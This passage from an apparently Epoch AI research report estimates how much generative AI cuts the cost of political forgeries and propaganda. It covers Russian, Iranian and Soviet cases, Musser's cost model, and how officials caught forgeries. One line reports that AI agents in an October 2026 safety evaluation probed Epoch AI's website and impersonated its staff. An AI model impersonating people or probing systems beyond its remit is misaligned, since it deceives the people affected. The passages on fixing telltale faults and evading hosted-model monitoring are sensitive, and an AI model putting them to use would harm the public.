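Exposure seems to have hurt the operation, since output fell steeply after mid-2019, but the campaign continued. Recorded Future (2021), a security company, found the operators still relying almost entirely on edited screenshots and pictures of forged documents, and still failing to reach the mainstream. It attributed this failure partly to platforms suspending accounts, alert forum moderators and researchers who knew the pattern. The campaign was still spreading false stories about President Zelensky around the time of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to B2B Cyber Security's summary of research by Mandiant, another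 security company.

### Two sets of letters from November 2019

On 5 November 2019, someone calling himself Kirk Miller posted a letter on Indybay, an American site where anyone can publish. In the letter, Greenland's foreign minister, Ane Lone Bagger, seemed to promise US Senator Tom Cotton a referendum on independence from Denmark "as fast as possible", and to ask for 30 per cent more money to organise it. A Reddit account in Miller's name posted the story the same day and never posted again. Within a week, a Russian version had appeared on Latvian, Azerbaijani and Ukrainian sites, mostly posted by accounts that posted nothing else.

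The Danish newspaper *Politiken* asked the minister's office, which called the letter a forgery. The Russian embassy in Denmark denied responsibility. In *Secondary Infektion redux?*, DFRLab found very little engagement and several mistakes common among Russian speakers with intermediate English. It found no clear evidence that the same people had run Secondary Infektion, though Nimmo and colleagues later listed the letter among that operation's stories. An assessor should record the sponsor as probable, citing the shared method.

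The forgers took more care over content in the second case. On 20 November an article on the German site Homment presented two forged letters from Janis Sarts, who directed a NATO centre in Riga that studies strategic communications. The letters said that Latvia would spend €60 million on new cybersecurity units. The invented figure matched a real grievance, because Latvia's government was giving medical workers €60 million less than it had promised them in a pay rise. DFRLab's *Lingering Infektion* reports that Sarts posted the letters on Twitter a day later with the language errors marked up. The article drew two engagements on Reddit. Of the 13 comments there, three seemed to accept its premise. DFRLab thought Russian actors were the most likely culprits but had no direct evidence.

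### The UK–US trade papers

Secondary Infektion's one clear success used documents that seem to have been genuine. In October 2019 a Reddit account posted papers from trade talks between Britain and the United States, with an introduction in the operators' usual clumsy English ("Great Britain is standing on her knees"). Other accounts posted versions in German, and a Twitter account sent the papers to British politicians and journalists. Somebody posted the Reddit link on the message board 4chan four times in quick succession on 23 October, and again the next day, according to the BBC's *General election 2019* coverage. The operators routinely spread material this way, and for about a month these posts, like their earlier ones, drew little attention.

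Then someone emailed the papers to activists and to the Labour Party. Labour's leader, Jeremy Corbyn, presented them to the press shortly before the December general election, drawing extensive coverage. Nimmo (2019), in *UK Trade Leaks*, noted their resemblance to Secondary Infektion, and on 6 December Reddit banned 61 accounts that it linked to the campaign, 12 of which had amplified the papers. Moscow denied involvement. The British government declined to comment on the papers' authenticity, and the BBC noted that no official had called them forgeries.

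The operators used genuine documents this time and also sent them straight to people with a reason to use them, so the case doesn't show which change made the difference. Nimmo and colleagues thought it unlikely that the social media posts had led to Corbyn's press conference. A forged paper emailed to Labour might have got further than one posted on Homment, although Labour would presumably have checked a document before basing part of its campaign on it. A language model could have improved the introduction but could not have supplied the genuine papers.

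### Stolen documents with false additions

Forgers can also start from genuine papers, as the makers of FM 30-31B did. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, uses the term "tainted leak" for the online version, in which forgers place false material inside a larger set of stolen documents.

Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) reconstructs one almost line by line. On 7 October 2016 David Satter, an American journalist whom Russia had banned, typed his password into a fake Google page. On 22 October CyberBerkut, which described itself as a group of pro-Russian hackers, published documents from his email. Several showed no sign of alteration. One was a report by Satter on a project at Radio Liberty, the American-funded broadcaster, and somebody had changed it:

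- The original listed 14 articles and the published version listed 24. Almost all the additions were real articles, mainly about corruption around President Putin, and several were Navalny's work.
- The forgers removed references to Radio Liberty, so that one broadcaster's project looked like a secret programme to pay journalists at many outlets.
- They adjusted the dates to fit the extra articles.
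- They added an article by a Russian journalist that was supposedly due to appear two days later. Citizen Lab found no trace of it, so either the forgers had surveillance reports on the journalist or they made it up.

CyberBerkut published the report as images of its pages, which lack the metadata that might show who had edited a file. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti then cited "over 20" reports meant to discredit Putin, a number that came only from the forgery. The main audience seems to have been Russians, whom the state could already reach through outlets it owned, so the forgery was easy to distribute, unlike the Greenland letter.

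Citizen Lab could prove the changes because Satter supplied the original. In an earlier case, CyberBerkut had published Open Society Foundations documents altered to show payments to Navalny's anti-corruption group. The forgers had typed a dollar amount into the column for approval dates, but better evidence came when a different website, DC Leaks, published the same stolen files without the changes and *Foreign Policy* compared the two sets. A person smeared by such a document can do little without the original, which the owner of the stolen file may not want to release.

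Editing the stolen material took at most fifteen days, and a model could have saved only part of that time. Stealing and reading the mail were bigger jobs. Citizen Lab linked the attack on Satter to a phishing campaign against at least 218 people with ties to 39 countries, whose mail would have been in more than a dozen languages. It thought that only a professional, well-funded organisation could have analysed so much material. Language models are good at sorting and translating text, so AI may contribute most to a tainted leak before any forging begins. Citizen Lab found strong circumstantial evidence that the Russian government sponsored the campaign, but no proof.

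A quick warning can limit the effect of mixing forgeries with stolen files. When files stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign appeared just before the French presidential vote in May 2017, the campaign immediately announced that they included fakes, and the electoral authority advised the media not to relay the files. Campaign staff later claimed to have planted some of the fakes to waste the intruders' time.

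### Copied news sites

Endless Mayfly is Citizen Lab's name for a network that built imitations of real news sites between 2016 and 2018. Citizen Lab's *Burned After Reading* (2019) counts 135 fake articles, 72 look-alike web addresses and 11 invented people who promoted them. The operators copied text, code and layout from the real site, then registered a web address that differed by a letter or the domain ending, such as "bloomberq" for Bloomberg. Once a story had attracted some attention, they usually deleted it and redirected the link to the real outlet's site. Citizen Lab judged with moderate confidence that the network was aligned with Iran, mostly because of its themes and its ties to a group of pro-Iranian websites.

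The measured audience was small. Citizen Lab found 44 shortened links with 21,686 clicks in total, 76.5 per cent of them on just three links. In September 2017, hundreds of apparently automated Twitter accounts posted 2,716 links to a fake *Atlantic* article. The shortened link they used received 2,560 clicks, less than one per post.

But three of the 135 articles fooled mainstream outlets, and one of them was more successful than anything Secondary Infektion forged. In the summer of 2017, soon after several Arab states had cut ties with Qatar, a fake page of the Swiss news site *The Local* reported that six of them had asked FIFA to strip Qatar of the 2022 World Cup. Reuters reported the story, other outlets including *The Jerusalem Post* and *Haaretz* followed, and Reuters had to retract it. The claim fitted the week's news, and a trusted agency spread it.

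The network's approaches to individual journalists went badly. In November 2018, someone using the name "Mona A. Rahman" sent Ali Al-Ahmed, a critic of the Saudi government, an article on a page that looked exactly like the website of Harvard's Belfer Center. Al-Ahmed noticed typing errors, a wrong web address, and a Persian letter in Rahman's supposedly native Arabic. A language model would have fixed the typing errors and the Persian letter, but not the web address.

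Doppelganger, a Russian operation that began in the spring of 2022, used the same technique and paid for advertising. Meta announced in September 2022 that it had removed 1,633 Facebook accounts and 703 pages that promoted more than 60 websites, many of them copies of outlets such as *Der Spiegel*, *Bild* and *The Guardian*. The operators spent about $105,000 on advertising, and about 4,000 accounts followed the pages. That is about $26 per follower, although the advertisements also reached people who never followed the pages. Meta later attributed the operation to two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 of the operation's web addresses and said in court papers that the companies worked under the direction of Putin's presidential administration.

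Internal documents from the Social Design Agency also leaked in 2024. Their best-known figure, 33.9 million comments in four months, is for early 2024, when the operators already had AI tools, so it doesn't belong in a pre-AI baseline. The 2022 figures are usable. In 2025, DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* used AI-generated pictures of politicians to illustrate its account of Doppelganger and a second operation.

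### Hacked news sites

The people behind Ghostwriter hacked real news sites to publish their forgeries. Foster, Riddell and colleagues (2020), in the Mandiant study *'Ghostwriter' Influence Campaign*, dated the campaign to at least March 2017. It mainly targeted audiences in Lithuania, Latvia and Poland, and its main theme was hostility to NATO's presence there. According to Security Affairs, the intruders often replaced an old article with a fake one instead of adding a new post, which presumably made the change harder for the site's staff to notice. They also sent material from spoofed email addresses. The fabricated items included quotations, correspondence and a letter in the name of NATO's Secretary General, according to Vumetric's *Anti-NATO Disinformation Campaign Leveraged CMS Compromises* (2020).

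Opinion pieces citing the fakes then appeared under the names of at least 14 invented locals, journalists and analysts. SecurityWeek listed some of the open-submission sites that published them. The intruders later also used the hacked social media accounts of Polish officials.

Mandiant at first said only that the Ghostwriter campaign suited Russian security interests. In 2021 its *Ghostwriter update* tied at least some of the campaign to an espionage group it calls UNC1151. Mandiant's analysts later had strong technical evidence connecting that group to Belarus, but one of them told SC Media that they could not show that Belarus ran each of the forgery operations.

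Exposure had less effect on this campaign than on Secondary Infektion. Duo reported that researchers linked more than 20 further incidents to it in the year after the first report, and in 2022 another incident spread the claim that a Polish gang was taking organs from Ukrainian refugees. This is possibly because forum moderators who know the pattern can delete a burner account's post, while a news site's readers see an article planted by hackers whether or not researchers know the pattern.

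### What was already cheap

By 2022 a forger could quickly and cheaply copy a newspaper's layout by scraping its code, register a look-alike address, edit a screenshot and post anonymously. Generative AI adds little to any of these steps. It could add more to tasks where people still had to work with language, such as writing in seven languages, keeping a persona going, or reading thousands of stolen emails.

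The hard part was getting a trusted outlet to carry the forgery. The Cardiff University researchers describe operators trying to persuade established influencers to spread forgeries, since repetition by a known figure makes a forgery more credible and hides its origin. Forgers could rely on friendly state media, but those mainly reached their existing followers. They could also hack a site, but that took skill and worked only until someone noticed. Otherwise they had to hope that a journalist would make a mistake.

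The two largest sets of forgeries give a rough idea of how often mainstream media picked up such material. Secondary Infektion's 250 or so images produced no known mainstream pickup in the countries they targeted, and Endless Mayfly's 135 articles produced three, or 2.2 per cent. If every item were an independent attempt, these results would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2 per cent for Secondary Infektion and about 0.5 to 6 per cent for Endless Mayfly. But each set came from a single team with the same habits, so the items were not independent and the uncertainty is wider.

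At a success rate of 2.2 per cent, a forger needs about 45 fake articles for each success, and AI makes 45 articles very easy to produce. But ten times as many articles would not necessarily fool ten times as many newsrooms. By late 2018, when Endless Mayfly's personas approached reporters at *The Jerusalem Post*, the reporters publicly denounced them as fakes.

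## What a forgery cost, and how much of that AI can remove

How much money AI saves a forger depends on what the writing cost before and what share of the operation's budget it took. The evidence consists of American estimates of KGB spending, which are hard to use, and data on pay and quotas at Russian troll farms, which are sparse but fit the question much better.

### Soviet budgets and production times

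The most quoted figures come from the CIA study that the House Intelligence Committee released in February 1980. *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style* (U.S. News & World Report, 1980) reported the CIA's belief that as many as 50 KGB technicians worked on forgery and that the Soviet Union spent at least $200 million on special campaigns against the United States in 1979. *Newsweek Article Entitled "The Soviets' Dirty-Tricks Squad" of 23 November 1981* (1981), held in a CIA file, reported further CIA estimates that Service A, the KGB department that ran disinformation, had 50 full-time staff and $50 million a year, and that the KGB produced four or five major forgeries of US documents a year.

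Dividing spending by the number of forgeries gives a cost per forgery that is not very meaningful. The result would be $10 million to $12.5 million using Service A's budget, and $40 million to $50 million using the figure for the special campaigns.

The money paid for a lot besides forging. *U.S. News* described the $200 million as covering both propaganda and covert operations. *Newsweek* counted planted articles as disinformation, along with rumours such as the story Soviet diplomats spread in 1979 that the United States had organised the seizure of the Grand Mosque in Mecca. Spreading a rumour doesn't require a forged document. And $50 million for 50 people is $1 million each, so most of the budget can't have been forgers' pay. The two magazines also disagree about who the 50 were. *U.S. News* describes them as forgery technicians, while *Newsweek* gives 50 as the size of the whole department.

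The count is also too small, since it covers only the major forgeries of American documents that officials knew about. A forgery could also be used more than once. If FM 30-31B appeared in some 20 countries, its cost per use was a twentieth of its cost per document, and an assessor has to decide which of the two costs to compare with AI's.

The origin of the budget figures is doubtful. In an October 1982 memo, *"KGB" by Brian Freemantle* (1982), the CIA's director, William Casey, asked where the figures in a table in Freemantle's book came from and how anyone had arrived at them. The table, which claimed to give American intelligence estimates, put $100 million a year against the Soviet campaign over the neutron bomb (a nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation) and another $100 million against the campaign over "TNF", the theatre nuclear forces that NATO planned for Europe. Two years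 later, Casey told guests at a Halloween party that the Soviets had spent about $100 million on the neutron bomb campaign, according to InsideHook's *Inside a '$100 Million' Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago*. The table's two figures add up to $200 million, so they may just be the special-campaigns estimate cut in half.

Production times are more useful. The International Communication Agency's 1982 report, held in the Reagan Library, said that most major forgeries took months of intensive effort, but that the Soviets had recently produced a classified State Department cable in two weeks. It didn't give the number of people who worked on either. If a major forgery took three people four months, or one person-year, 50 forgers could have made 50 a year, about ten times as many as the CIA reported. Either the forgers spent most of their time on other things, or the teams were bigger,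 or most of their output went unnoticed. The cable does show that a practised service in a hurry could make a forgery in two weeks without AI.

### What a troll farm paid for a post

There are better data on mass posting, where workers wrote short comments to a quota. At a 2020 workshop, experts still disagreed about whether machine-written propaganda would be cheaper than paying people. Musser (2023) tried to settle this in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, using press reports about two Russian employers, the Internet Research Agency and Cyber Front Z. Cyber Front Z seems to have some link to the Agency, and a reporter for the St Petersburg outlet *Fontanka* investigated it in 2022 by getting a job there.

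| Employer | Pay per hour (2022 dollars) | Quota per hour | Cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, job adverts, 2014–15 | $2.86 to $9.53 | Not reported | Unknown |
| Internet Research Agency, from its 2014 budget | $3.62 to $5.44 | 5 to 6.25 tweets | $0.72 to $0.87 |
| Cyber Front Z, 2022 | $1.41 to $2.78 | 20 to 25 comments | $0.07 to $0.11 |

The pay ranges are wide mainly because the rouble was unstable and nobody knows whether a shift lasted eight hours or ten. Musser published the pay and the quotas but did not pair them by employer. The last column pairs them, assuming the same shift length for both, and shows that a tweet cost about eight times as much as a comment. The tweeters were running accounts, so their pay probably covered some account upkeep as well as writing. The commenters also had to find posts to reply to. Even the "writing" cost therefore includes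 some delivery work, which a text generator on its own would not remove.

Musser instead let any wage from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour combine with any speed from 5 to 25 posts an hour. A human-written post then costs between $0.06 and $1.91, with an average of $0.44. That average falls between the two real rates, so it is not an estimate of either.

### Musser's model

The model compares paying people to write posts with paying people to check posts that a language model has written. It has five inputs:

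- w is the worker's hourly wage.
- L is the number of posts a worker writes in an hour without AI, so a human post costs w/L.
- α is how many times faster a worker can prompt the model and check its output than write a post from scratch. In an hour the worker therefore gets through αL outputs.
- IC is the inference cost, the price of running the model once to produce one output.
- p is the share of outputs that are usable, perhaps after a light edit.

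Each output costs w/(αL) in checking time plus IC. Since only a share p of them is usable, the operator has to pay for 1/p outputs to get one post. AI is cheaper when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

If a writer earns $4 an hour and produces 10 posts an hour, each post takes six minutes and costs $0.40. If checking a model's output is five times as fast as writing a post (α = 5), each check takes 72 seconds and costs $0.08. Inference adds $0.01, bringing the cost to $0.09 per output. If 75 per cent of outputs are usable (p = 0.75), each usable post costs $0.12, which is 70 per cent less than a human-written post.

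Rearranging the inequality gives a break-even p of 1/α + IC × L/w. Here that is 0.2 + 0.025, or 0.225, so the model pays for itself even if the worker throws away three outputs in four. Musser ran 10,000 random combinations of the inputs and found an average break-even of about 0.25, with 95 per cent of results between 0.12 and 0.51. At p = 0.75, the average saving on a campaign of ten million posts was about $3 million, or 67 per cent, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

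Most of that range comes from wages and writing speed, as the two Russian employers show. With α, p and IC as above, the cost of a tweet falls from 80 cents to 23 cents, and the cost of a comment falls from 9 cents to under 4 cents. That would save about $5.7 million on ten million tweets and about $530,000 on ten million comments.

Musser calculated from Twitter's published data that only three governments, those of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, had each posted more than ten million inauthentic tweets by December 2021. Russia had posted about five million. These are undercounts, because Twitter released data irregularly and other platforms aren't included. But ten million human-written posts at 44 cents each cost only $4.4 million, so AI can't save more than that on them.

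The value of α is probably the weakest part of the model. Musser had no data on propagandists and took a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers using code-completion tools. A propagandist checking a two-line comment may be faster than that, and someone checking a long article in a foreign language may be much slower.

The cost model also leaves out quality. Troll farms save money by pasting the same text repeatedly, which gives investigators an easy way to find them. An operation that copies most of its posts would save little on writing by using a language model, but it could make every post different. Musser counts this as a benefit not included in the cost figures, along with fluent prose from people who don't speak the language well.

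### What monitoring adds

An AI company that hosts its model can watch for propagandists and ban them. Musser assumed that each ban takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, which costs the operator about $6.84 on average. If the only model available were a hosted one that produced usable text 75 per cent of the time (p = 0.75), the company would need to catch about 4 per cent of outputs to make the operator return entirely to human writers. Catching less than about 0.1 per cent would make hardly any difference.

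The picture changes once the operator can download an open model, which nobody can monitor. A propagandist facing too many bans would simply switch, so the most that monitoring can add is the cost of using the slightly worse model. Where the open model is 90 per cent as reliable, Musser put this at under $250,000 for ten million posts. (The paper also gives $740,000 for a hosted model at p = 0.75 and an open one at 0.70, but its own formula yields just under $100,000 for that case, so the larger figure looks like a mistake.)

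The gap has probably narrowed since. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. This lag is unlikely to matter much for a two-line comment. If the hosted model were usable 98 per cent of the time and the open one 95 per cent, monitoring could add at most about $30,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

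Real operators don't always take the cheapest route, though. Musser noted that in 2023 networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which suggests that their operators were using a hosted model and not reading its output. Monitoring can stop such operators. It can also help identify them, a benefit that doesn't appear in a cost model.

States also gain little from building their own model in secret. In Musser's example, training one for $4.6 million costs less overall than adapting an existing open model for $600 only if the state generates more than roughly 410 million posts.

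### The 2023 inputs in 2026

Musser's inference prices are badly out of date. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. The price of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question at the end of January 2025 to $0.0004 a question in less than 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the yearly fall, which range from about threefold, on one mathematics test, to a thousandfold.

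For the cost of a propaganda post it hardly matters which of them is right. At the slowest of these rates, Musser's one cent would have shrunk to about 0.03 cents in three years. But inference was only a small part of the cost to begin with. This is what different improvements do to the $0.12 post, against $0.40 for a human one:

| Change from the 2023 case | Cost per usable post | Saving against a human writer |
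|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 cents | 70% |
| Inference becomes free | 10.7 cents | 73% |
| p rises from 0.75 to 0.95 | 9.5 cents | 76% |
| Checking becomes twice as fast (α = 10) | 6.7 cents | 83% |
| All three | 4.2 cents | 89% |
| Nobody checks; 2023 inference price and p | 1.3 cents | 97% |

As long as a person reads every output, the saving can't exceed 1 − 1/α, which is 80 per cent when α is 5. Cheaper models matter more where labour is very cheap. For a 9-cent comment like Cyber Front Z's, free inference raises the saving from 59 to 73 per cent, because the cent spent on inference was a large part of the AI version's cost.

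Musser cites an experiment in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote 18 propaganda articles, of which the researchers rejected two as off the point. That puts p, the share of usable outputs, at 89 per cent, though by a low standard. For short posts in a major language, 95 per cent or more seems likely in 2026, unless the model refuses the request. For longer and more specialised work, p is probably lower. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six leading models on tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. Writing a fake policy paper is closer to those tasks than writing a tweet is.

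A better model can raise both p and α. With a fixed model, raising one tends to lower the other, because a worker who spends longer on prompts and edits makes a larger share of outputs usable but gets through fewer. An operator saves more by dropping the checker, which is possible whenever a bad post does little harm to the operation. Musser suggests that this already made sense in 2023 for campaigns meant only to distract people, because the quality of any one post doesn't matter.

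### Fabrication's share of the bill

All of these savings are on writing. If writing was only a tenth of what an operation spent, a 70 per cent saving on it takes 7 per cent off the total, and if it was half, 35 per cent. (An operator that kept spending the same amount would get more output instead, as the people behind the fake news site DC Weekly did once they had a language model, and the size of that gain depends on the same share.)

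No public financial records seem to show what share of a forgery campaign's cost went to producing content. Musser warns in a footnote that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the content, as Kapoor and colleagues also expected, but gives no figure. Musser's model leaves out the cost of accounts because it describes an existing propaganda outfit that is deciding whether to adopt AI and has already paid for them. This reasoning holds only if the accounts last.

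Most of Secondary Infektion's accounts were used for only one post. Its operators spent at most 14 minutes creating and using one Reddit account, which at $4 an hour cost up to 93 cents. With 40 cents for the post, the total is $1.33. Having AI write the text lowers that to $1.05, a saving of 21 per cent, compared with 70 per cent on the text alone. The operators presumably got faster with practice, but the text would still have to cost much more than a tweet to make up most of the total.

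The Internet Research Agency gives a rough upper limit on how much AI could save. BuzzFeed News reported in 2014 that the agency had a budget of $10 million, half of it for payment in cash, and Musser takes this half to be wages for its 600 staff. If all 600 had only written, a 70 per cent saving on writing would have cut the total budget by about a third. Some of them must have been managers, technicians or designers, so the true saving would have been smaller. Advertising can also be a large expense. Doppelganger's operators spent $105,000 on it, which would have paid for about 240,000 human-written posts at Musser's average cost per post.

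*Time*'s *Moscow tries harder* (March 1981) reported a CIA estimate that the Soviet Union spent $3.3 billion a year on propaganda, including $700 million for Radio Moscow's foreign service and $550 million for the news agency TASS. Service A's $50 million was about 1.5 per cent of that. The share is small partly because the total includes radio stations that Moscow would have paid for with or without forgeries. It makes little sense to count those stations as a cost of forgery. The forgers used them almost free, as they did for the Rockefeller letter. Someone without a state broadcaster would have to pay for an audience or do without one.

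Spending money on distribution didn't reliably get material into print either. The CIA's copy of the same piece, *Time Magazine Article "The Propaganda Sweepstakes"* (1981), recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union gave Kenya's new national news agency free equipment for receiving TASS bulletins, but the Kenyans were soon using it to receive Reuters. A former Kenyan journalist told *Time* that the TASS material arrived days later than Reuters and was too old to print.

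AI may make delivery cheaper as well. In October 2026, during a safety evaluation run by another company, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. An agent that can do this can presumably also register accounts and answer messages. Keeping a hundred accounts running for a year while a platform looks for them is much harder, and Musser's footnote is about that cost.

Some organisations may not want the savings from AI. Musser points out that a department whose standing depends on its headcount has a reason to avoid AI. The Chinese government posts an estimated 448 million social media comments a year, and one study found that most of the writers are salaried officials. If they write comments as part of another job, a model that writes faster won't reduce the payroll. Russia used few deepfakes for years after the technology became available, although analysts had predicted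 a wave of them. Musser suspects that ease of use influences propagandists more than capability does, which would mean that easy-to-use chatbots matter more than a final tenfold drop in price.

### A single forgery

The arithmetic for posts doesn't apply to a document like FM 30-31B. A troll farm that posts a bad comment has wasted 12 cents, but an intelligence service that mails a bad letter may expose the whole operation, so somebody has to check it carefully whatever the model costs. If one good letter is enough, it makes little difference whether the model gets it right three times in four or one time in ten, because the forger can generate a hundred drafts and is limited only by the ability to tell which is best.

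According to U.S. News & World Report, the CIA thought that by 1980 Soviet forgers were already masters at imitating the style of American bureaucrats and had the right inks, paper and printing presses. Photocopying then made much of that equipment unnecessary and meant there was no original to examine.

The forgers still needed genuine material. The guidance that accompanied the 1982 report, held in the Reagan Library folder, told American embassies to control access to letterhead, telegram forms, official stamps and photocopiers, and to be careful with contact lists, personnel rosters, appointment schedules and calendars. The list partly reflects what officials were able to protect, since they could restrict access to letterhead but couldn't stop forgers from learning good English. But according to the report, Soviet-bloc countries also went to great lengths to collect American forms, letters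 and signatures, which they would hardly have done if these were easy to invent.

The report reproduced one forgery that, according to the report, only a very close examination would expose. The forgery had the wrong expiry date, the wrong country code for the Netherlands, no classification mark on one paragraph, and outdated instructions for lowering the classification. Better writing wouldn't have fixed these procedural mistakes. A current AI model might have, if the rules were public or the forger had a recent genuine document to show it. In that respect, AI makes stolen documents more useful to forgers.

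Approval also took time. According to the State Department's *Soviet Active Measures Focus on Forgeries*, a proposal could start in Moscow or with KGB officers in the target country, the two worked closely on it, and a sensitive one might need the KGB leadership's consent.

To see what this does to the estimate, return to the forged letter from Orland's defence minister. These person-days are invented, and they cover fabrication only:

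| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain genuine letters and a signature | 20 | 20 |
| Study the minister's titles, diary and quarrels | 10 | 3 |
| Draft the text | 2 | 0.5 |
| Lay out the page | 1 | 0.5 |
| Check it and get approval | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 31 |

AI saves a little under a quarter of the work, mostly in research, because drafting took only two days without it. If Varsia's service already has the minister's letters on file, the total falls from 20 days to 11, a saving of 45 per cent. To apply this to a real service, an assessor needs to know what is in its files, which the public record rarely shows.

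A forgery can also be ready before the event that makes it useful. FM 30-31B existed before Moro's murder, so faster drafting would not have brought that opportunity any sooner. AI would have helped adapt the manual for each new country, by translating it and drafting a plausible covering letter.

Pictures of real people are different, because making them was the difficult part. The CIA needed a lookalike for its Sukarno film. Epoch AI reported in December 2026 that American adults correctly identified images from early versions of Midjourney, an AI image generator, about 71 per cent of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54 per cent of the time. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. A forger who wants a photograph of a minister at a meeting that never took place no longer needs a lookalike, a camera or much skill.

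## How forgeries were detected, and what AI changes

Better prose and pictures help a forger most if forgeries were usually caught because of flaws in their writing and images. American officials in the early 1980s described how they recognised Soviet forgeries, in enough detail to test whether this was the case.

### The checks

The International Communication Agency's 1982 guide for embassies, in the Reagan Library folder, and the State Department's note of April 1983 describe much the same checks. They fall into six kinds:

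- Language: whether the supposed author would write like this. One letter from an American company referred to "competent bodies", a literal translation of a Russian euphemism for the security services.
- Format: the typeface, classification marks, file numbers and addressee.
- Internal facts: names, dates, job titles and reference numbers.
- Surfacing: how the document arrived. Forgeries usually came free, by post, as photocopies with no return address. A covering letter often explained that the sender was outraged by the contents and too frightened to sign.
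- Known policy: whether this government would say such a thing. In July 1978 journalists in Paris received an interview in which Vice President Walter Mondale supposedly called the leaders of Israel and Egypt unsuited to negotiating a peace.
- The supposed author: whether that person admits to writing it.

In most cases, the last check was probably enough for the American government to know that a document was fake. If a letter carried an American general's signature, officials could ask the general. They needed the other checks to work out who had made the forgery and to convince a Greek editor or a Belgian minister, who had little reason to believe an American denial. Knowing that a document is fake, proving it to others and identifying the forger are separate tasks, and AI affects them differently.

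Officials could sometimes prove a forgery without finding a mistake in it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Forgeries from Moscow*, the press attaché at the Czechoslovak embassy in Washington asked a US Information Agency official for a copy of an unclassified letter, and the official secretly marked the copy before handing it over. *The Washington Post* and *U.S. News & World Report* later anonymously received a letter in which the same official appeared to describe a campaign to exaggerate the deaths at Chernobyl. The forgers had kept the letterhead and signature and replaced the text, but the marks were still there. *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012), a history of the American effort against Soviet disinformation, apparently describes the same case and names the official as Herbert Romerstein.

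A digital signature does a similar job for a computer file, since anyone can check that the holder of a particular key signed exactly that text. But a leaked document usually arrives as a scan or photograph, which nobody expects to carry a working signature.

### The eight forgeries of 1982

The State Department's note describes eight new forgeries that surfaced in 1982, while Schoen and Lamb count nine. The table lists the faults that officials described and what became of each document.

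| Forgery | Language fault | Other fault | Sent to | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark–Stearns letter: a US official alludes to a coup in Greece if Andreas Papandreou wins the election | None described | None described in the text, but it surfaced months after the election | Athens newspapers; a conference in Madrid | An Athens daily reported it as doubtful |
| Haig–Luns letter: NATO's commander discusses a nuclear first strike with its secretary general | None described | "Dear Joseph", where Haig habitually wrote "Dear Joe" | Press | Printed in a Belgian weekly, then in a Luxembourg communist paper |
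| Gas pipeline memo: the Commerce Department on ending Europe's pipeline deal with Moscow | None described | Misspelt the name of the secretary who supposedly signed it | Journalists and European Community officials | Not stated |
| Aviation Personnel letter: a New Orleans firm recruits pilots for South Africa | Stilted; "competent bodies" | Letterhead and signature copied from the firm's form letter to jobseekers | Press | Printed in several African papers; the firm swore an affidavit that it was forged |
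| Falklands press release: the US defence secretary insults Argentina | Awkward phrases; "Brazilia" for Brazil | The real release with that number was about contracts | Latin American diplomats in Washington | Perhaps reported to their capitals |
| NATO exercise memo: links exercises to air crashes in Italy | British spelling, "manoeuvre" | Army postal code with three digits instead of five; cover page from an unrelated handbook | Italian news agencies | Newspapers carried an agency story calling it a fraud |
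| Northrop letter: an aircraft maker invites South Africa to see a fighter | None described | A 20-cent stamp, the wrong postage for abroad | Press | Published as real in a Paris weekly; also printed in Zambia |
| "Downstream Operations": US and Israeli planning for the invasion of Lebanon | Bad grammar and spelling | Oversized seal; postal code of the government's publications office | Arab countries and Arab communities in Europe | Not stated |

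The Aviation Personnel letter, the Falklands release, the NATO exercise memo and "Downstream Operations" have language faults, and each also has another fault. That is four of the eight forgeries, or five if the misspelt name in the pipeline memo counts as a language fault. Six of the eight went to the press, and three of those seem to have been published as genuine: the Haig–Luns, Aviation Personnel and Northrop letters. The State Department says so outright only of the Northrop letter, so the other two are inferences from its account.

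Forgeries in clean English were not obviously more likely to be published as real. Of the six that went to the press, one of the two with language faults was published as real, as were two of the four without. Six cases can't establish much, but if bad English had been the main obstacle, the forgeries without faults ought to have been published as real at least somewhat more often.

The State Department thought that a forgery's success often depended as much on what the recipient already believed as on the forger's skill. The Northrop letter fits this view. The Paris weekly *Jeune Afrique* had a photocopy of the envelope with the wrong stamp on it. Two months later it printed Northrop's denial beside the letter and declined to say which was right. In 1978, *De Nieuwe*, the Belgian weekly that later printed the Haig–Luns letter, had printed a letter forged in the name of the same secretary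 general, Joseph Luns.

This list is a biased sample, like other lists of detected forgeries, and officials also had a reason to leave faults out. Under the 1982 guide, embassy staff were not to give too many specifics when exposing a document, because the Soviets would learn from them.

### What a language model would have fixed

A current model would have removed "competent bodies", "manoeuvre" and "Brazilia" without being asked, and would have spelt the Commerce Secretary's name correctly. Six of the eight forgeries would still have had a fault that the State Department described. The exceptions are the Clark–Stearns letter, in whose text the Department described no fault, and the pipeline memo, which contained other lapses that the Department didn't specify.

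A forger who also used the model to check the forgery could have removed more faults. A model with web search can find public information such as the length of an Army postal code, the owner of a ZIP code and the price of an overseas stamp. It could probably find the real press release too. The forger would have to think to ask, although "list everything an expert would check" might be enough. Three faults would remain. Haig wrote "Dear Joe" in genuine letters that the forger may not have had. Aviation Personnel could recognise its own form letter. The NATO memo needed its own cover page, which a forger would have had to steal or invent.

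None of this would stop the supposed author from denying authorship, so the American government would have known about all eight forgeries anyway. Proving it to others would have been harder. Without an error such as a wrong postal code to support the denial, an editor would have to decide whom to trust.

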